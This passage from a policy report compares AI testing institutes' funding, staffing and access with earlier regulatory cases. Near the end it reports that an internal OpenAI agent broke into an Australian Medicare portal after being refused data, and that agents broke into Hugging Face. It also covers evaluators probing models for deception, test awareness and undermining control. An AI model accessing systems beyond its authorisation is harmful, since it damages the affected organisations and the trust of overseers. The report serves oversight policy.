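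Each explanation gave opponents something new to dispute. The chemical industry, the White House budget office and committees of the National Research Council all criticised the EPA's methods. By the mid-1980s, people's views on the science closely matched their environmental politics. Officials made matters worse by picking friendly reviewers. In 1981 the agency defended its decision not to regulate formaldehyde, a suspected carcinogen, by citing a panel made up mainly of industry experts and its own staff.

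The EPA recovered some of its standing by sending its judgements to outside scientists. Later in the 1980s the formaldehyde industry produced new data suggesting the chemical was less dangerous to people than the rat studies implied. The EPA was not convinced, but this time it asked its Science Advisory Board to review its assessment. The board demanded stronger support for the assessment, so the agency convened a separate expert panel, which agreed that the new data needed more validation. That settled the argument for the time being. The EPA won because scientists with no apparent stake had backed it through a procedure that others accepted, not because it knew more about formaldehyde than the companies, which had funded the institute that did the new research.

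Politics and competence partly overlap in this history. Some critics were right about the science. For example, one EPA consultant had studied chromosome damage near the Love Canal waste dump without a contemporary control group. Outside review worked best on narrow questions about well-studied chemicals, while the broader dispute over how cautious to be about cancer continued.

### Testing by permission

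The EPA could regulate a chemical over its maker's objections. But government AI testers mostly see unreleased models only with the companies' consent, so they have a reason not to offend them.

Suppose publishing a harsh finding about a company is worth *b* to the public, all future access to the company's unreleased models is worth *V*, and publishing creates a probability *p* of losing that access. Even a tester who cares only about the public will keep quiet if *pV* is greater than *b*. With invented values of 10 for *b* and 100 for *V*, the tester would publish at a 5% risk of exclusion but keep quiet at 20%. Hiring better staff can make the problem worse, because better staff would learn more from future models, which raises *V*. A law that guaranteed access would bring *p* close to zero.

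The risk may be small in practice. A company that excludes a government tester loses free help in finding faults, and may have to explain itself to the press or the legislature. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that OpenAI and others had even talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. They may have found CAISI too gentle to worry about, or preferred it to security agencies that might delay their releases. Testers also have less reason to keep quiet about models already on sale, which they can examine without the company's permission.

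Governments can put pressure on companies too. The June 2026 executive order that called for a classified test of hacking abilities also lets developers voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that developers could apparently release a model despite the government's concerns, but might face legal and financial retaliation. If a developer held a model back for fear of retaliation, that would not show that it considered the government the better expert.

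Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, argue that some of what governments lack would be easy to obtain by law. Their example is a rule proposed under President Biden that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their internal safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it, so officials lost a source of information for reasons unrelated to their technical skill.

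Winter and Bullock only partly support the view that access and political choice matter more than capacity. They want governments to spend almost without limit on capacity, and they warn that an agency that starts collecting information late will not have learned how to use it.

### Findings that nobody has to use

Even a tester with full access may have no influence. According to Transformer, CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it.

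The FDA's review of aspartame, an artificial sweetener, had a similar weakness. The agency appointed three scientists as judges. They heard evidence from other scientists and concluded that only more testing could show whether aspartame caused brain tumours. Their opinion was advisory, and the FDA approved the sweetener for some uses without waiting for more tests. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, contrasts this with the agency's review of sulfites, which keep food from discolouring but had caused fatal allergic reactions. A panel heard from consumer groups and food companies at a public meeting, then decided that warning labels would not be enough. It recommended banning sulfites in some foods, notably fresh produce on salad bars, and the FDA agreed.

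The FDA followed its sulfite panel and overrode its aspartame panel. Both consisted of qualified scientists, so expertise alone cannot explain the difference. Jasanoff attributes it partly to procedure, because the sulfite panel discussed whom to protect and at what cost, while the aspartame panel kept too strictly to the science. Two cases cannot establish this, especially as people had already died from sulfites, which could also explain why the FDA followed that panel.

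An office whose advice nobody has to follow can still have an effect if it publishes its findings. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the example of the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and also sets safety standards. CAISI has no power to set binding standards, and in June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that such consequential decisions should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye". He also warned that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

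Officials may listen to a government AI institute even when no law requires them to. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that it appears to have more influence across government than CAISI, and that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. This influence is less secure than a role written into law, because a new prime minister could choose a different adviser.

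A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI such a role and raise its annual funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, expects the bill to let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better". He thinks larger changes come in bursts, after long periods when nothing happens, and that a frightening event could set one off.

### Could outside evaluators take over?

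Authority could also move from developers to third-party evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models with developers' consent. A minister who trusted neither the company nor her own staff could follow the evaluator's judgment. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted such outside testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that this approach leaves an "unclear mission for government evaluators", since companies would rely on their own tests and on outsiders they had hired.

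The main objection is that companies choose these evaluators, can limit what they see and can drop them. Evaluators therefore have the same reason as government testers to avoid offending companies, and less protection if they do. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that private companies largely control the data and computing power that audits need. A minister who relies on an evaluator may therefore still depend on what the developer chooses to reveal.

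Several proposals would weaken the company's control. A memo on the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* page suggests a clearing house to accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to audits. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license independent auditors and require frontier developers to use one, although a developer could ignore its auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer.

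The car industry offers some evidence that outsiders can stay credible while taking industry money. In 1980 the EPA and car manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute to fund research on exhaust fumes. Both funded the institute, but advisory panels and review procedures kept them at a distance from the research. After problems emerged in an EPA consultant's work on carbon monoxide, the institute ran a new study. Jasanoff reports that its results caused no political controversy. But the institute's researchers could study carbon monoxide without a carmaker's permission, while an AI evaluator with equally independent funding would still need a developer to give it access to an unreleased model.

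### Bank capital, 1996 to 2017

Bank supervisors once wrote banks' own models into the rules, then restricted their use without becoming better modellers than the banks. Banks must fund part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose money. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors and central banks agree international standards, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Supervisors fixed the weights, counting an ordinary business loan in full and a home mortgage at half its value.

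In 1993 the Committee proposed similarly simple rules for trading losses. Large banks objected that their own models measured the risk better, and in 1996 the Committee let them use those models. Each bank estimated a ten-day loss that it should exceed only 1% of the time, and supervisors required capital of at least three times that estimate. Supervisors also checked each model, without having to build a rival one, by comparing its daily predictions with actual results. Over 250 trading days, a good model should underestimate the loss on two or three. If it did so on ten or more, supervisors normally raised the multiple from three to four.

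The Committee's 2004 agreement, known as Basel II, extended the idea to loans. With a supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate how likely its borrowers were to default and, in the advanced version, how much it would lose if they did. Lower estimates let the bank hold less capital, so it had a financial interest in producing them, much as an AI company has an interest in finding its own model safe.

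In 2013 the Committee published comparisons of the results banks got when they applied their models to the same hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified set of trades, the highest capital requirement was more than twice the lowest, though differences between national supervisors explained some of the gap. In the exercise on loans, 32 large banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. The choice of model could raise or lower a bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points from a 10% benchmark. The comparison showed that the banks' models could not all be right, but it did not show which bank was right.

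The Committee's 2017 reforms limited how much a bank could gain from a low estimate. If *M* is the bank's total risk-weighted assets using its approved models and *S* is the total using only the supervisors' standard weights, the bank must count the larger of *M* and 0.725 × *S*. The second amount is called the output floor. In the invented example below, three banks hold identical loans, which come to €100 billion under the standard weights.

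| € billion | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the bank's own models | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| Total that counts under the floor | 85 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Minimum capital without the floor (8%) | 6.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Minimum capital with the floor (8%) | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Supervisors can apply the floor to Banks B and C without finding a mistake in either bank's model. Both banks may still know far more about their borrowers than the supervisor does, but their estimates can't reduce the capital they need below the floor. The rule may require Bank B to hold too much capital, because its loans may be as safe as it thinks. Supervisors accepted that drawback so that they no longer had to win every technical argument with a bank.

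This is good evidence that governments can curb companies' expert authority while the knowledge gap stays wide, but weaker evidence that capacity doesn't matter. Supervisors needed enough skill to design the comparison, and they had long-standing powers to inspect banks. They could also rely on standard weights based on decades of experience with loans. A similar rule for AI might require minimum safeguards for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever the developer's own tests showed. But governments have no agreed scale for how dangerous a model is, so setting a sensible minimum would be much harder.

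Political decisions can delay a rule as well as produce one. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until governments adopt them. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to finish in 2030, while Britain postponed the start of its version to 2027.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead people to expect different answers to five questions of fact.

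| Question | If governments are catching up | If the gap is widening | If access and politics decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff and money:** can public institutes hire and keep people able to check developers' claims? | Budgets grow and experts stay | Companies outbid governments, and experts' knowledge soon goes out of date | Institutes gain staff, but little influence unless their powers also grow |
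| **Access:** what do developers let testers see, and can they take it back? | Testers see more with each new model | The most important models and records stay inside the companies | Access follows laws and bargains, whatever the testers' skill |
| **Findings:** do government testers discover serious problems that developers missed? | Often, and across several companies | Less often as models become harder to test | Sometimes, but testers may be unable or unwilling to publish them |
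| **Cost and secrecy:** does checking a claim become harder faster than public testers improve? | No, because testing stays much cheaper than training | Yes, as training costs rise and companies publish less | It depends on what the law makes companies disclose |
| **Whether decision makers listen:** whose technical judgement do governments follow? | Increasingly that of their own testers | Mostly that of developers | That of whoever has legal standing or political favour |

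## Staff, money and leadership at the government institutes

UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, although most of the leading companies whose models they test are American. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute a large funding increase, while Congress had given CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row. Both institutes recruit from the same small pool of researchers and face similar limits on ordinary salaries, so the gap in money and staff comes mostly from each government's choices.

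### Comparing the budgets

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, says the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025, which would last just over three and a half years at that rate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, gives a figure of £360 million, or about $480 million, without saying which years it covers. It puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million for 2026 alone. On annual figures, the British institute has between six and nine times as much money as CAISI, although dividing the Star's two figures would suggest almost fifty times as much.

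FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. IFP puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the government spread over 2025 and 2026.

Two published comparisons of the institutes' funding seem to disagree because only Transformer's counted the loan. In July 2026, Transformer reported that UK AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. At the New York Times' exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and 8.8 times its $10 million without it. Both comparisons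 are roughly right, though one-ninth would have been slightly closer than one-eighth.

The lower total probably better reflects CAISI's funding at the end of 2026. The loan's second and final fiscal year ended in September, so unless something replaced the loan, CAISI lost a third of its money just as Britain announced an increase.

The gap is wider still relative to the size of each government. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the national budget. That figure reflects priority rather than need, since testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

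### Proposals to give CAISI more

The table below compares CAISI's funding with the main proposals. The last column is a rough conversion at about $454,000 a person. That figure is based on IFP's costings, which start with $350,000 for each employee, add 10% for overheads, and then add 18% of that total for contracts, grants and computing.

| Annual funding | What it is | Staff it could support |
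|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress, fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | The AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI that runs basic evaluations | 57 |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a CAISI that can do all the work in the administration's AI Action Plan | 185 |
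| $100 million | The draft Great American AI Act | 220 |

A House committee approved the $20 million bill unanimously in June 2026. Even if the bill became law, CAISI would receive the money only if Congress also provided it in a separate appropriations bill. The bill authorises less than the administration requested. IFP notes that the administration made its request before Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out, so officials might now want more.

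Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a procedural rule that kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Both explanations may be true. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the larger amount, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". With supporters in both parties and the White House, CAISI does not seem to have been held back by open opposition, but its budget was still $10 million a year in November 2026.

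### Britain's extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI as part of that month's budget. Neither HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) nor The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the number of years this covers, so the size of the annual increase is unclear. The Treasury also announced £23 million over three years for a new institute on the economics of AI. The money for UK AISI may cover the same period, but that is a guess.

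| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Total per year | Multiple of CAISI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £120 million | £186 million | 25 |
| 3 years | £40 million | £106 million | 14 |
| 5 years | £24 million | £90 million | 12 |

If the existing £66 million a year continues, as these totals assume, UK AISI's budget will grow by more than a third even in the least generous of the three cases. Funding in Britain, but not in the United States, fits the prediction that governments will catch up.

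### How many people work there

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times counted "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which hired one of the institute's strategists as its chief executive that autumn, says she had seen the institute grow "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years.

The lower figure may leave out non-researchers, but that would not explain the whole difference. IFP says that organisations like UK AISI have six to ten technical staff for each support worker. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 support workers, for a total of at most 117. Even a total of 200 would require at least 170 technical staff. The institute could have that many, since "more than 100" sets no upper limit, or CAIF may have rounded up generously. Either way, the institute grew several times over in two years, which is unusual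 for a government body that hires specialists.

CAISI's size is less certain. Transformer says that UK AISI has more than three times its staff, which would give CAISI about 30 people if the British institute has 100, and up to about 60 if it has 200. IFP's costings suggest 33 people for $15 million. Neither figure is a headcount, but both fit the Associated Press' description of CAISI as "tiny". Thirty people would have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, Chinese models and technical standards, while several American companies release new models every few months.

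The Associated Press also reports departures from CAISI but doesn't say how many people left or where they went. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026. In a team that small, losing two or three people like him could leave nobody able to check a company's claims about a class of risks.

### What the institutes and the companies pay

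In September 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers who try to break models' safeguards, listed salaries from £65,000 for the most junior recruits to £145,000 for the most senior. The institute adds a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary to reach these amounts. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so almost half of the pay exists because the normal scale would not attract suitable candidates. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

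The maximum pay hasn't risen lately. An earlier advertisement on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* page offered the same £145,000, with a base salary of £68,770. The institute has since raised the base by about 8% and cut the allowance by the same sum. The most senior researchers therefore gain a slightly better pension but take home no more, and inflation has reduced the value of their pay.

Britain's £145,000 is about $195,000, almost the same as the $195,200 that IFP uses as its benchmark for CAISI's technical staff. That benchmark is the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal scale. IFP says senior researchers would need more, which the law allows in some cases. Britain built a larger institute because it had the budget to offer more posts, not because it paid much more than Washington could. The jobs may also have looked more secure.

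Developers pay far more than the government institutes. According to the New York Times, many of UK AISI's staff gave up "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. Taken literally, that means at least $2 million, or ten times the institute's top salary. The phrase is a journalist's summary and describes people whom the companies especially wanted, so it is weak evidence of what an average engineer earns. But the Federation of American Scientists also estimates a large gap, with developers paying senior researchers at least five times the federal cap.

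Shares in a developer can matter more than salary. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. On those figures, $100,000 of shares from early 2023 could become more than $20 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares. No public body can match this, and a researcher who leaves a developer in 2026 may give up unsold shares as well as a salary.

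The institutes have nevertheless found recruits. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The institute gives him and his colleagues access to unreleased models and the chance to publish. Because pay is low, the institutes also tend to attract people who care about the subject, and who may therefore be unusually committed to particular views about the dangers of AI. The companies' higher pay has limited the institutes' choice of recruits, but UK AISI has still grown.

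### Changes at the top of UK AISI

Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in September 2025 for a more senior post overseeing AI policy in the department that then housed the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont replaced him. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and he ran the institute for just under a year.

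Most of the leadership then changed within two months. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete would become director, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. By then the government had also scrapped the institute's parent department. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said Leung would give up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of the month, for personal reasons. She stayed at the institute as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer.

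De Zoete and Burnikell were still in charge on 30 November, when they signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. Neither became known as a machine-learning researcher. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that de Zoete advised a Conservative education secretary and ran the digital side of the campaign to leave the European Union. He has also founded a company and helped to set up the institute. Burnikell is a career civil servant. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute, and later led its research and evaluation teams.

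The institute had three heads in twelve months and lost a full-time chief technology officer. That would damage most research organisations, but the new leaders knew the institute well, and two of the people who left their posts moved closer to ministers. According to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), Ilott now runs a taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Leung advises the same taskforce on security. The institute now has less full-time technical leadership, while the centre of government has more people who understand what evaluations can show. The quality of the institute's testing probably now depends more on its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, both in post in mid-2026.

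### Changes at the top of CAISI

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy during President Trump's first term, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 21 July 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while also running CAISI's parent institute, and he still held both jobs in November. By then, CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, and its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.

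There is little evidence that this turnover harmed CAISI's technical work. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing models and doing research as before. But an acting director with another full-time job has less time to argue for funding or hire people, and a researcher considering a job offer would notice that the last outside expert to take charge lasted four days. Transformer suggests that putting CAISI's role into law would make the center more stable and so help it attract talent.

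Burns, a researcher from a leading company, had agreed to work for the government, which then dismissed him. His case fits much better with the view that political choice matters most than with the usual argument for a widening gap, which is that companies will outbid governments for experts. However, one dismissal is little evidence of why less prominent staff leave.

### Knowledge and outlook of former company staff

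UK AISI says that its technical staff come from companies, universities and nonprofits, but it does not publish the share from each. In its advertisement, it mentions alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former company staff are easier to find among its senior staff. Leung led OpenAI's governance team, and Irving and Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

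These people's knowledge of developers' methods goes out of date quickly, which may be an argument for short stays. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty", and some UK AISI staff use the same phrase about their own jobs. An institute with 100 researchers who each stay for two years has to hire 50 people a year, and its researchers will have been there for one year on average. Such high turnover would have done serious harm at the Federal Aviation Administration, where engineers needed long practice to judge an aircraft design. In AI, a recruit who left a developer last month may be more useful than a tester who left one five years ago, as long as enough people stay to remember what earlier tests found.

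Short stays also mean that many testers will soon need another job, and developers are obvious employers. A tester who expects to apply to OpenAI next year has a personal reason not to embarrass it, in addition to the institute's interest in protecting its access. Even without that motive, people who trained at the same few companies may share assumptions about which dangers are serious and what counts as a good test. Those shared assumptions are one way the companies could keep setting the field's standards, as Sending's argument would suggest.

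UK AISI's research programme partly supports this worry. It concentrates on cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and loss of control over AI systems, which developers also treat as the most serious risks. But a government with an intelligence service would probably have chosen cyberattacks and weapons anyway, and the institute also studies how AI could manipulate people and how society can adapt to it. A better test would compare the faults that a developer's former employees find in its models with those that their colleagues at the institute find.

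The known departures of senior people from the British institute are slight evidence against a revolving door between it and frontier developers. In 2026 Beaumont went back to an intelligence agency, Leung took a university fellowship alongside her new government roles, and the strategist Brigit Goebelbecker went to CAIF. None of them joined a frontier developer. But moves by junior researchers, whom companies would most want to hire for their technical skills, attract less notice.

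Burns's removal points to another drawback of hiring from companies. Officials may discount a former employee's judgement, however good, because they distrust the company. Rival developers might also hesitate to show unreleased models to someone who could return to a competitor. An institute can reduce both problems by hiring from several companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, as UK AISI has done. CAISI has only about thirty people, so it has less room to do this.

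### Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

The October package also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If the lab receives the full amount, two-thirds of its resources will come from those two companies. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a biology company in London, will be partners.

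The credits may be worth less than they appear. "Up to" allows for a smaller amount, and the companies presumably value the credits at their own prices, which can be well above what the models cost to run. The lab also can't spend credits on salaries, laboratory equipment or a rival's software. Still, it may get far more use of leading models than it could have bought with its £100 million, and its scientists will learn what those models can do in biology by using them every day.

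But they will learn it as customers. A company that pays for most of the lab's computing could cut it off, or let the credits run out once the lab's methods depend on them. In the earlier calculation about testing by permission, the credits raise *V*, the value to the government of staying on good terms with a developer. A minister thinking of restricting an OpenAI model would now have to consider what might happen to the country's biosecurity work, and she might hold back because the government depends on the company rather than out of deference to it.

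The risk to model testing is indirect, because the lab is separate from UK AISI, which has its own public funding. The lab also has two suppliers and could move work to the other if one withdrew, provided its scientists had kept their tools compatible with both. The Treasury's announcement presented the credits as "a vote of confidence" in Britain and quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Eastern Eye noted that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. Those details matter because a lab that uses the credits for one-off studies could manage without them, whereas a national system for spotting outbreaks would need a replacement ready before they ran out.

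## What developers let government testers see

By May 2026, developers were often voluntarily giving CAISI access to models before release and with reduced safeguards. Deeper access, to training records and employees, has gone mainly to private evaluators that the companies chose. The European Union can legally demand such access, but it began enforcing its rules by asking companies for information.

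### Seven levels of access

Suppose a developer claims its model never tries to get around the limits the company sets for it. The table shows what an outsider could learn about this claim with each kind of access.

| Access to | What an outsider could find out |
|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the model breaks the limits in situations that testers think to try, once the public is already using it |
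| A pre-release version | The same, early enough for the company to fix the model or delay it |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Whether the model itself respects the limits, or only the filters around it stop it |
| Reasoning records | Whether the model considered breaking a limit, or suspected a test |
| Model internals | Whether activity linked to deception appears even when the written reasoning looks innocent |
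| Training records and internal-use logs | Whether the model has broken a limit inside the company, and whether training rewarded it for doing so |
| The company's offices and staff | Which of those records exist, and which incidents worried employees |

Anyone can test a model that is already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models under "no company involvement", and those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer, Z.ai, published the weights in June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Published weights let outsiders study a model's internals as well as its answers. American officials may therefore be able to study the internals of some Chinese models without permission,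 and in more depth than those of American models that developers let them test. However, the weights do not reveal how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2.

Pre-release access requires the developer's consent. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed developers, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. It also said it had worked with the British and American institutes. Not every developer was as open at first, and press reports in 2024 described UK AISI's pre-release access as uneven.

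The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models. If they all came after the 2024 agreements, the institute completed about two a month. NIST did not break the total down by company or separate tests before release from tests after it, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer withheld its best model.

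NIST also said the government had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A new administration can therefore change what testers look for, even if the companies are as willing to cooperate as before. The agreements support testing in classified environments, though NIST did not say whether any of the 40 evaluations took place in one. Its announcement gives no minimum testing period and no list of what a company may withhold. The 30 days in the June 2026 executive order are a maximum, so a developer could offer less.

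### Safeguards, reasoning and internals

When a model refuses a dangerous request, a tester can't tell whether it could have answered. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps testers find out. Testers also need the ordinary version to see how well the safeguards work.

METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its June evaluation. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Testers can use this reasoning to see whether a model noticed that it was being tested or looked for a way to cheat. The reasoning is better evidence of bad behaviour than of its absence, because it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

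METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post. In this case, the evaluator's greater access came with more company control over what the public learned.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outsiders need more than the ability to query a model to audit it rigorously. Evaluators have since asked to see more of how companies build and use their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its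 monitoring covers every internal use, as on its model.

A company might let outsiders check records that it would not hand over. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work, developers would have less reason to refuse access on the grounds of trade secrets.

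### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health research agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for national health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

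The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days later, on 10 September.

| Stage | Time it took | Reason for the delay |
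|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet found the incident in its own records |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts |
| From the email to Services Australia reading it | Almost 36 hours | The email went to an inbox for tips from the public |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 days | Services Australia first had to confirm the fault |

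Testing the public version of ChatGPT would not have revealed the breach, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. A lack of technical skill was not Australia's main problem either. Once Services Australia had read OpenAI's email, its cybersecurity team took about four days, including a weekend, to confirm that the portal was vulnerable. The agency might have found the intrusion in its own server records, but it did not know to look. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

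OpenAI itself had the records for weeks without knowing what was in them. It found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of past incidents. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. At that rate, CAISI would use up its annual $10 million in less than three weeks. A government that obtained a developer's logs would also need enough computing power to search them, or have to rely on the company's search.

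Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. A reporting duty could have eliminated most of the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the breach but did not disclose it. It would have done little to shorten the preceding 54 days unless it also required the company to monitor its agents more closely. At the October hearing, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learnt "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, though Australian law does not yet require it to.

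### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team such access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it will show evaluators the evidence and let them report their conclusions. It says it wants to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, the same gap that governments face.

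OpenAI named four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists what the companies and evaluators have announced.

| Evaluator | Company | What it will examine | Time and main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks and safety practices | Has begun; METR will publish its results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How the company builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays for the work |
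| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them | Six people for four months, on agreed questions and models |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that one run |
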